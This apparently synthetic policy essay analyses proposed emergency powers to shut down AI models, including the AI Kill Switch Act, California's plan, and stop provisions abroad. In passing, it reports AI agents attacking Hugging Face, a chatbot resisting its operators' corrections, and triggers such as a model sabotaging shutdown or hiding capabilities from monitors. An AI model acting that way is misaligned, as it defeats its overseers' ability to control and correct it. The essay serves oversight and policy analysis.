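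An AI statute would therefore be easier to enforce if it listed exactly what an official may order and for how long, because judges could check an order against the list, as the justices did with the verbs in IEEPA. Judges may be especially reluctant to second-guess an official's judgment about a danger when the government cites foreign affairs. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 note in the Harvard Law Review, describes administrations that promote a measure to the public as help for domestic industry and then defend it in court as foreign policy.

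Judges do sometimes examine the facts. Diamond cites a Trump-appointed judge who blocked the president from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that his determination was "simply untethered to facts". Five courts also stopped the administration from halting construction of offshore wind farms, despite its national security claims.

But even a court willing to examine the facts may act too late. The June order kept Anthropic's models offline for 19 days. *Youngstown* moved unusually fast but still took longer than that, and a case as slow as *Learning Resources* would have ended when both models were a year old.

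### The claim that politics restrains presidents and law does not

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that statutes and courts do little to restrain a modern president, especially in an emergency, and they doubt that law could do much better. Legislators know less than the president and act more slowly, so they hand him power. Judges fear being wrong about a danger they cannot assess, so they defer to him until it has passed. Posner and Vermeule think politics restrains him instead, because he needs public support and loses it if people stop trusting his motives. A president who means well may accept limits voluntarily to show that he can be trusted.

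If they are right, a 72-hour limit on AI shutdowns protects a company only to the extent that voters would punish a president for ignoring it. Supporters of preparing emergency powers in advance could then no longer assume that a power with legal limits would do less harm than an improvised one.

But the claim weakens their opponents' case just as much, because the lack of a shutdown statute would hardly stop a president who would ignore a 72-hour limit. Refusing to pass the statute would then prevent little abuse, and the decision would depend mostly on whether preparation made a crisis less damaging.

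The two Supreme Court cases are evidence against the strongest version of this view. Truman gave up the mills during a war, and Trump gave up tariffs that were central to his economic policy while his party controlled Congress. Posner and Vermeule could answer that both men obeyed because defying the Court would have lost them too much support. But defiance loses a president support largely because voters, officials and investors care whether he obeys the law. The law professor Richard Pildes argued similarly in *Law and the President* (2012), a review of their book, that law and politics cannot be neatly separated, because a president's reputation for obeying the law affects how much support he has.

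This reply is a reason to prefer limits that the public can easily check, such as a 72-hour maximum, to limits that depend on whether a model is dangerous.

The reply is weaker when people are frightened. After the attack on Pearl Harbor made Americans fear for their lives, the Court deferred to the government in *Korematsu*. *Youngstown* and *Learning Resources* arose from a steel strike and trade deficits, which did not cause that kind of fear, so they are not much of a guide to what judges would do a week after an AI system had shut down hospitals.

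The government has also resisted limits outside such moments. Boston 25 News' *The Latest* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright extended an emergency order forcing a Michigan coal plant to stay open, although a court had set aside the department's earlier actions. The department was still working within the legal system, as it had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* (2026) reports that the war with Iran continued after both houses of Congress passed a war powers resolution earlier in the year, and that campaigners urged Congress to sue.

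### Limits that do not need the holder's help

Some limits fail as soon as the holder stops cooperating, while others take effect unless somebody else steps in to help him.

| Limit | How the power ends | Whose cooperation this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal by the president | He chooses not to renew it | The holder's |
| Termination by Congress | He signs a joint resolution, or two thirds of both houses override his veto | The holder's, or a very large majority's |
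| Automatic expiry | The date passes | Nobody's |
| Approval by Congress within a deadline | Either house declines to approve it | Nobody's |
| Prompt judicial review | A court rules against the order | A court's |

Any of these limits can still fail if the holder of the powers openly breaks the law and other people obey him. But once the powers expire automatically, he has no valid order to show them.

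Automatic expiry had a small test in 2025, when Trump took control of the District of Columbia's police under a law that allowed him 30 days unless Congress extended it. He said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act, but Goitein points out that none of the 137 emergency provisions covers the city's police. Congress did not extend his control, and it ended when the 30 days ran out.

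Automatic expiry may suit AI shutdowns particularly well, because the developer runs the model and can switch it back on without asking anyone once a suspension expires. A prisoner in a detention camp cannot walk out when the law authorising his detention expires. An official could still sign a new 72-hour order every three days, so the statute would have to forbid a second order on the same facts unless someone else consents.

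Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, a national emergency would end after 30 days unless both houses of Congress voted to approve it, and each yearly renewal would also need their approval. A president now needs the support of 34 senators to keep an emergency going, but under the bill would need a majority in both chambers. The president could not avoid the vote by redeclaring the same emergency during the same term. *Chadha* would not be an obstacle, because Congress would be passing a law to continue the emergency instead of vetoing the president's use of it.

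Lee's bill has two weaknesses as a model for AI. A president whose party controls both houses might get approval for almost anything, and the 30-day limit is too long, since the June order ended after 19 days. The bill also exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, so it would not have stopped the tariffs.

For AI, the first outside check would probably have to come from a court within days. Congress could require the government to give a judge its evidence within 48 hours of an order, in secret if necessary, and provide that the order lapses if the government misses the deadline or the judge has not upheld it by the fifth day. Delay would then work against the official, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it works against the company. With so short a deadline, though, a judge who needed more time with the evidence might have to choose between releasing a dangerous model and approving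 an order he did not understand.

Such limits would also have to become law. Diamond thought in April that Trump would almost certainly veto any bill reducing his emergency powers. After Democrats won both chambers in November, the law professor Ilya Somin urged Congress, in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), to use the opportunity to begin constraining them. Limits on a new AI power might be easier to pass than limits on an old one, because a president who wants the power may accept limits to get it, but once he has it he can veto any further limits.

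## Whether a power to stop AI can be kept from becoming a power to command it

Deadlines and court review limit how long an official's order lasts, but the content of the order matters at least as much. An official who can only switch a model off for 72 hours has crude influence, but one who can change the answers millions of people get from it in the 72 hours before an election might affect the result. Supporters of a bounded power therefore need a statute that lets officials halt a model without letting them control what it does.

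### What a holder gains from each kind of power

A government could have four kinds of power over an AI system. It could stop the system for everyone, choose who may use it, direct what it does, or take it over and run it on government computers.

A power that can only stop an AI system for everyone is the least useful to someone who wants to abuse it, because he loses the system too. He cannot use it to write propaganda or search his opponents' messages while it is shut off. If he can choose who uses the system, he can keep it for his allies and deny it to a hostile newspaper. If he can direct the system or take it over, he gains a tool that he could use for years, perhaps without outsiders noticing.

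But an official can also stop models selectively. If ten companies offer similar models and he stops nine, he has chosen the tenth for everybody. The June order against Anthropic raised this worry because it left comparable models alone. A statute could require officials to treat equally dangerous models alike, but officials may not have time to compare models in an emergency.

An official can also use the threat of stopping a model to influence what it does. Suppose he privately tells a developer that he will suspend its model unless it stops criticising his tariffs. In this invented example, the developer would lose $10 million for each day offline, thinks there is an even chance that he means it, and would pay up to $50 million to keep its independence. If the law caps a suspension at three days, the expected cost of refusing is $15 million, so the developer refuses. If the law sets no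 limit and the developer's lawyers expect the suspension to last 60 days, the expected cost is $300 million and the developer gives in. Requiring a judge's consent might cut the chance of a suspension to one in ten, but the expected cost of a 60-day suspension would still be $60 million, and the developer would still give in. A short maximum therefore weakens threats as well as limiting the damage from the orders officials issue.

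The developer is especially vulnerable to government demands when it wants to switch the model back on. Perez recounts that in June Anthropic trained a new filter to block the demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards, the government validated the fix, and access returned in stages. That was a sensible outcome if the flaw was serious, but no statute limited what the government could ask for. An official who alone decides when a model may return can demand changes to its answers as easily as changes to its security. Without rules for restarting a model, the power to stop it therefore includes much of the power to direct it.

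The power could also put pressure on foreign governments, because their citizens depend on American models. A country that fears losing access may change its policies even if no one has threatened it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on U.S. technology.

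### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power and require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, one supporter argues that no law now guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

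The bill covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These thresholds would spare small developers, but the secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year afterward. The factors to consider include any that "the Secretary determines relevant". A hostile secretary could therefore try to bring in a smaller critic or leave out a larger ally, but only by issuing a rule, which is slower and more public than an order.

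Before issuing an emergency order, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing.

| Covered incident | How much depends on the secretary's judgment |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down | Some. Records may show what happened, but the text does not say that the AI system itself must have interfered |
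| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Least. Others can count deaths, though they may dispute the cause and the size of the losses |
| A system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Much. Someone has to infer what the system was hiding |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Most. Many malfunctions could fit |

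Only the trigger for deaths and economic damage requires any harm. The others let an honest secretary act early, for example when a model hides its abilities from its monitors, but a dishonest one could use them to act over very little. In 2025 the Grok chatbot, made by Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated answers, and Perez classes the episode as a system resisting its operators' first attempts to correct it. A secretary could arguably call that a loss-of-control scenario, although the problem was what the chatbot said.

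The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the test used a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that agents that have escaped onto the open internet are no longer in structured testing, but the bill does not settle this.

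The secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the secretary of Commerce and the director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto an order, and both serve the same president. Nobody outside the executive branch would have to approve an order. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

The company would carry out the order itself. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could verify this by audit or on-site inspection.

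Orders need not begin with a full shutdown. They must be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model, disable one of its capabilities or move its users to an earlier version. These milder steps would spare hospitals that depend on a model from losing it entirely, but they also give an official finer control. An order to disable a model's answers about elections would have a similar form to an order to disable its ability to write computer viruses.

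The bill would also let the secretary cut off individual users, as well as stop a system for everyone. After a covered incident, he could order a company to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that he identified as posing a risk of another incident, or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. Terms of service are long and users often break them. If a secretary had a newspaper's account suspended on this ground, the company could argue that the order was not proportionate to the incident, but the newspaper could not use the bill's appeal procedure, which is open only to the company.

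A request for reconsideration within 48 hours would not pause the order. The company would have 60 days from the order to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule, but it does not forbid the court to suspend an order while it decides.

Few companies would risk disobeying in the meantime. The fine for violating the emergency provisions could reach $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for coverage, would owe that entire amount in 25 days. The secretary could impose the fine only after notice and a hearing, but could apply it to every day of the violation. The bill has no penalty for a secretary who invents an incident.

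The bill's main protections against a hostile holder of the power, then, are that orders must be proportionate, that the company carries them out itself, and that a court can intervene, though it may act too late. The bill's orders do not expire, so the developer in the threat example would still face the $300 million risk. Because the bill has no exclusivity clause, a secretary of Commerce could also still send a letter like the one in June.

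These faults can still be corrected, because the bill has not advanced far. Lieu introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on July 23, and PolicyRisk lists eleven cosponsors by October 5, two of them Republicans. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Those margins make passage easier but fall well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

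### California's proposal

California's government proposed its own shutdown power in November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that state officials worked on with four outside experts. They include independent testing, verified shutdown procedures, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

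According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could act only on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order.

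The California power would be narrower than the federal bill's in some ways. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that it would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, so a company could avoid an order by acting first. Licensed auditors would also give regulators unredacted findings. If a court could see those findings, an official would find it hard to contradict them. But auditors would be a weaker check if they depended on the companies for business, so the experts suggested that the state consider assigning them itself. And because an order would end when the danger passed, a dishonest official could keep a model shut down by insisting that the danger remained.

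The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, which would give it continuing power over how companies do research. That may be a good idea, but its supporters cannot defend it as only a power to stop models.

Governor Gavin Newsom, who commissioned the recommendations, would hold the shutdown power only briefly, if at all. The legislature can take up bills from December 7, and Xavier Becerra has been elected to succeed him. Congress might also interfere through the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports. That threatens California's auditing plans more clearly than its shutdown power, and one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version that would let stronger state laws stand.

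Perez points out that California's 2025 law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model's deception of its developer, but gives nobody the authority to interrupt the model.

### Stop provisions abroad

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure, but only private overseers, usually in the organisation using the system, may use it, not public authorities. The European Commission can require a provider of general-purpose models to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hostile Commission could therefore do serious commercial damage, but it could not switch off a hospital's diagnostic system in place of the hospital's overseer.

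Under one South Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require an "emergency shutdown," but only to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. The grounds for a shutdown are narrow, but an abusive government would need only one willing agency head to invoke them. The law also lets a minister recommend, but not require, that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could demand the use of a function that a company never built.

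Chinese law openly combines the power to stop AI with the power to command it. Under rules from 2023, a company that finds its AI service producing illegal content must stop generating that content and correct the problem by measures such as retraining the model. If the company refuses, regulators may order the service suspended. The government can thus use the threat of suspension to enforce its instructions about what the model may generate, as in the invented tariff example. A later measure for humanlike chatbots requires a provider that finds a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records.

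Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, so it offers no stop provision to compare.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law, and a California law that cuts off licensees who remove a system's ability to label AI-generated content. Only three of them provide for stopping a system in operation.

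The count of seven in forty understates how common such laws are, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and twelve are international agreements, technical standards or company commitments. Nearly half of the other fifteen, all government instruments, contain a binding requirement. The survey's more useful finding is that none of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

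Coordination is hard because an AI agent often depends on several companies. If a developer stops its model from answering, the agent's program may keep running on another company's server and carry out instructions it has already received. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene, from the model to the power supply. A single authority over all six could stop an agent more reliably, but a hostile holder could use it against almost any online service. Voluntary cooperation avoids that danger but is less dependable. When security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which appeared in 2008, one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

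Preserving the evidence also protects developers, because without operating records a company cannot later prove that the incident never happened. The AI Kill Switch Act handles preservation better than most existing laws, but like them it has no rules for restarting a system.

### Safeguards against a hostile holder

Leaving execution to the company mainly prevents a takeover. An official without access to the servers cannot secretly retrain a model or use it himself, and the company's staff see every order, so they can object, go to court or tell the public. Relying on the company causes some delay, which is short if the company cooperates. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down in June. The delay grows if the company resists or if several companies have to act together. The arrangement fails if the company has lost control of the system.

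A company that depends on government contracts may also obey an improper demand. Perez proposes that whoever receives a stop command verify that it is genuine and that the sender is authorized to give it. He worries about impostors, but the same check would help against a real official who calls with a threat. If the law allowed stops only through a recorded channel, an engineer could refuse any other request without seeming to defy the government.

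Requiring the consent of several separate bodies can block orders that serve one official's private purpose. Suppose each outside body would approve 30 percent of abusive orders and 90 percent of justified ones. If the law requires two bodies to consent instead of one, and they decide independently, 9 percent of abusive orders and 81 percent of justified ones go ahead. The second body blocks more abuse, but it also raises the share of justified orders that fail from 10 percent to 19 percent.

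The two bodies must be independent, because a second approval adds little protection if the same president can dismiss the heads of both. A proposed California ballot initiative would give emergency powers to a new commission instead of a single official. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes seven appointed members with specified expertise, and the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* says they could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm. If appointments were staggered and orders needed a majority, one governor would find it harder to control the commission. But reaching enough members might take hours even if they were always on call, and they would need longer to decide if the evidence was technical or disputed.

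Public notice guards against secret orders and, if the law defines it broadly enough, against private threats. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to notify users, but it exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit. The public might know that a model was off but be unable to check why. Perez would require every order to state its reasons. The notice could name the model, the trigger and the end date while leaving out details that would help an attacker. If officials had a day to publish it, the notice would not delay the stop.

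The duty to publish would cover threats only if it applied to requests as well as orders. A duty that broad would have covered the request that delayed GPT-5.6. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the executive order behind the administration's voluntary framework rests on broad discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary accountability. Requiring officials to log every request to delay, restrict or change a model would expose such pressure, unless they broke the rule and the company kept quiet.

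Automatic expiry prevents an official from keeping a model off until its developer makes concessions. Perez would have each order expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary. The order would also have to state the conditions for restarting the model and who may certify that they are met, so an official could demand only what the order listed. Expiry does not delay the stop, but a dangerous model could be restarted if officials could not prepare their evidence in time.

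A stop order that expires automatically frees the developer if officials do nothing, whereas chips that need a periodically renewed licence stop working if officials do nothing. A hostile official could therefore halt a company by not signing the renewal, and a court would have no order to examine. Anyone who wants automatic expiry as a protection against abuse should be wary of these chips, even if they would help in a real emergency.

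Penalties for false findings are meant to deter officials from inventing emergencies. Congress could make it a crime for an official to certify an incident they know did not happen, or adopt Ackerman's idea of compensation from the agency's own budget. Compensation is more dependable, because a prosecution would need a Justice Department willing to act against a colleague, and the president could pardon the official. Neither penalty requires a wait before a stop, but an honest official who fears being penalized might spend hours seeking more evidence. Limiting the criminal penalty to deliberate falsehood would reduce that hesitation.

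How well a penalty works also depends on how the law defines an incident. A finding of a "loss-of-control scenario" would be hard to disprove, so Congress would have to narrow that trigger before it could punish officials for misusing it.

A statute could reduce the delay by putting most of these checks after the stop, for example by ending an order unless an independent body upheld it within two days. A hostile holder of the power would still have those two days, which could be the last two before an election. Congress could require the body's consent beforehand in the weeks around a national election, but that would slow the government's response to a real emergency in those weeks.

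## Whether the means could be built after a crisis begins

Checks on a shutdown order delay it by hours or days in a crisis. A government that has built nothing is delayed by however long the building takes. The loaded-weapon argument would be much stronger if the government could assemble the law and the equipment within a few weeks of seeing a clear danger, because waiting would then do little harm and would spare the country years in which an official could abuse the power. But a legislature can write a law far faster than engineers can track down chips or rehearse a shutdown.

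### How quickly the law could come

Officials can issue an order within days if they have a law to cite. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes and before anyone had established the cause. Perez points out that the agency used emergency authority it already had, and that it was still the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act, two days after China's. The Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5 three days after its release. So officials may not need an AI statute to act quickly, and the stronger reason to pass one beforehand is that it could limit what they do.

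Congress can also legislate quickly when it is frightened enough. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, though Congress has been much slower to legislate on AI.

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion on July 16. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to a chronology by the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day (OpenAI 2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that the bill was still in committee, 126 days after its introduction. Even if Congress had passed it that day, the Department of Homeland Security would have had another 90 days to write the rules requiring companies to maintain a means of shutdown.

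The delay had ordinary causes. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a broader AI package, a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into eleven bills to speed it up, but none had reached the floor by September 17. One sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow".

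The intrusion also killed nobody and was over before the public heard of it, so members of Congress had less reason to hurry than in 2001. If that explains the difference, Congress will probably pass an AI emergency law within weeks only after a disaster, when its members are least likely to insist on limits. An opponent of advance powers could reply that the months of delay in 2026 were useful because they gave outsiders time to notice that the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

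A shutdown statute would not have helped much in the first days after the attack, because officials would not have known which company to send an order to. Noticing the danger took even longer. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) reports that in September an independent researcher found evidence of the agents' activity against Hugging Face dating back to May 13. OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have led it to respond sooner. Better monitoring might have saved weeks.

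### Which technical means need preparation

Peter Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examined what a government would need to halt dangerous AI work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 measures and grades how ready the technology is for each.

| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
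|---|---|---|
| High: no technological obstacle | 15 | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; restricting what a data centre runs |
| Medium: significant effort needed | 12 | Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres; protecting model weights from theft |
| Low: not even a working prototype | 8 | Chips that verify their own location; software that monitors how chips are used; controls on consumer hardware |

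A measure with a high grade needs no new inventions, but a government may still need a long time to put it in place. A government could hire data centre inspectors within months of a crisis. Learning where smugglers had taken chips over the previous five years would be much harder. Barnett and his colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because they expect it to become more difficult with time.

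The researchers treat emergencies separately. Officials would first have to find the hardware a runaway system was running on, then keep the system from spreading, for example by having cloud companies verify their customers' identities. If copies had spread to home computers, finding them all might be impossible. The remaining options would include cutting power to parts of the electrical grid, and the researchers are not sure even this would work.

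A government without precise technical means therefore tends to stop more than it needs to. The June order about foreigners took Anthropic's models away from Americans too. Officials who lack information can also issue orders that are too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because it assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed, and the department issued a second order to the same effect. Supporters of prepared capacity can argue that better equipment and records would let officials use narrower orders.

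An unrehearsed stop can also do harm. Perez describes a fire in 2013 in the lead locomotive of an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. But the locomotive had been supplying air to the brakes that helped hold the train, which later rolled into the town and killed 47 people. A company that abruptly switched off a model might similarly discover that a hospital had been relying on it to schedule operations. The company could learn this safely in a rehearsal, but there would be no time for one in a fast crisis.

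Barnett and his colleagues assume that chips are the best point of control and that the aim is to stop AI from advancing anywhere in the world. Most emergencies would require much less. Anthropic needed none of the eight least developed measures to take down its models in June, because it ran them itself and could cut off access. A government would therefore need less than the list suggests to suspend one company's model. The researchers also call their grades preliminary.

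The list also includes tracking the whereabouts of leading researchers and monitoring their computers, which will concern anyone who fears abuse. The paper concedes that its measures would significantly expand government authority over AI, but argues that governments would have to be far more intrusive if they waited until dangerous systems were in use. This is plausible, but it leaves out the possibility that the danger never comes.

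### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks whether governments that do nothing now could still restrain AI later. He describes 15 developments that would make this harder and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse.

One of the five is the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A government could order a developer to delete such a model, but nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

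Progress in training methods reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability, and estimates of how fast range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. Two years later, it would take about 11,000 at the slower rate and only about 28 at the faster one. Inspectors could find 11,000 chips in a data centre, but 28 would be harder to find because they could fit in an office.

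Barnett has in mind a system in which governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather the chips into monitored data centres, restrict some research and verify one another's compliance. He acknowledges that his analysis matters less to governments that would accept a lower level of assurance, such as those relying on legal liability. A country that only wanted to be able to suspend its own companies' models could still do so after losing much of what he wants to preserve.

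He also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would justify acting now in any year, so Congress cannot use it to judge how much would be lost by waiting another year. The range from threefold to sixtyfold is too wide to settle the question. A few factories still make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so governments still have the option.

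Barnett thinks his recommendations would cost relatively little today, but he does not account for the risk of abuse, which differs greatly among them. A register of chips gives officials information but does not let them switch chips off. He also suggests that new chips should work only if they can prove their location, which could give a hostile official much the same power over a lawful owner as chips that need their licences renewed. Barnett notes that largely the same infrastructure is needed to halt AI development as to steer it, which makes it hard to build a power over chips that can stop AI without also being able to steer it.

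### What was missing in past incidents

Perez's study of 1,400 incidents provides more direct evidence than chip forecasts do of what has prevented people from stopping harmful AI so far. He took the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified them separately under rules he had fixed beforehand, and he resolved their disagreements by a set procedure. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

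In 972 of the remaining incidents, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those, somebody had a way to stop it and did not use it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but the means were missing. Perez classified 506 of these as lacking legal or institutional means and 126 as lacking technology.

| Kind of incident | Legal or institutional means missing | Technical means missing |
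|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| AI agents (also counted above) | 5 | 30 |

Many of the incidents with legal gaps involved deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, which an emergency shutdown power is not meant to address, so the large number of these gaps supports passing laws first less than it seems to. Incidents involving physical harm or agents are closer to the emergencies that worry Congress, and the gap in those cases was usually technical. But only six of the 30 agents that lacked a technical stop were software agents. Most of the others were vehicles and robots, and the missing technology could be something like a car's ability to recognise a lorry in bright light. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether anyone could stop a frontier model that had escaped.

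The data have other weaknesses. People are less likely to report a system that somebody stopped in time, so the 80 percent figure probably understates how often stops succeed. The two models agreed in about 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which they had agreed and changed the answer for five, which shows that both models can make the same mistake. He has no measure of how well they agreed on whether a gap was legal or technical. His rules also counted deepfakes spread through platforms as a legal gap, although he accepts that it is not technically feasible to screen for them reliably. The high count of legal gaps depends heavily on that choice, but the finding about physical harm does not.

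The 340 unused stops suggest that a government could have both statutes and switches and still fail if nobody recognised the danger or felt entitled to act. Training people takes time too.

### What has to come first

If a model escapes on a Monday and is disrupting hospitals by Tuesday, only technical means that already exist will help. The developer must know where its models run and have rehearsed shutting them down, cloud companies must be able to cut off a customer, and records must link an unknown agent to the company behind it. None of this requires chips that verify their own location.

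Less legal authority has to be ready beforehand. A developer that wants to stop its own model needs no order, and if a developer refuses, officials will probably find some older law to cite. A statute passed in advance would mainly give them a narrower power to use instead. It would need to cover only the time Congress takes to respond, which was about six weeks in 2001. It would be enough to allow orders lasting a few days, which officials could extend only with outside consent and to no more than about two months in total. Congress could decide on anything longer once it knew what had happened.

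In a slow crisis, where dangerous abilities spread over several years, Congress can more safely put off creating a power to order shutdowns, though events in 2026 suggest that it may let the time pass without acting. Chip records and the protection of model weights cannot be delayed as long, because a government may never recover what it fails to track or secure. Controls built into chips are the hardest case because they would take longest to develop and chips sold without them would remain in use for years, but the controls would also be among the most dangerous things to leave to an untrustworthy successor. A government could pay for prototypes now and postpone requiring the controls in chips. If it later decided to require them, at least one generation of chips would still lack them.

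A law requiring companies to keep records and rehearse shutdowns is therefore the most important one to pass early, because companies need time to comply. Congress could pass it without giving any official the power to order a shutdown.

A government may not know which kind of crisis it faces. The agents' activity against Hugging Face began ten weeks before OpenAI's announcement. That was enough time to prepare a response if anyone had recognised the danger, but the attack was over by the time the public learned of it.
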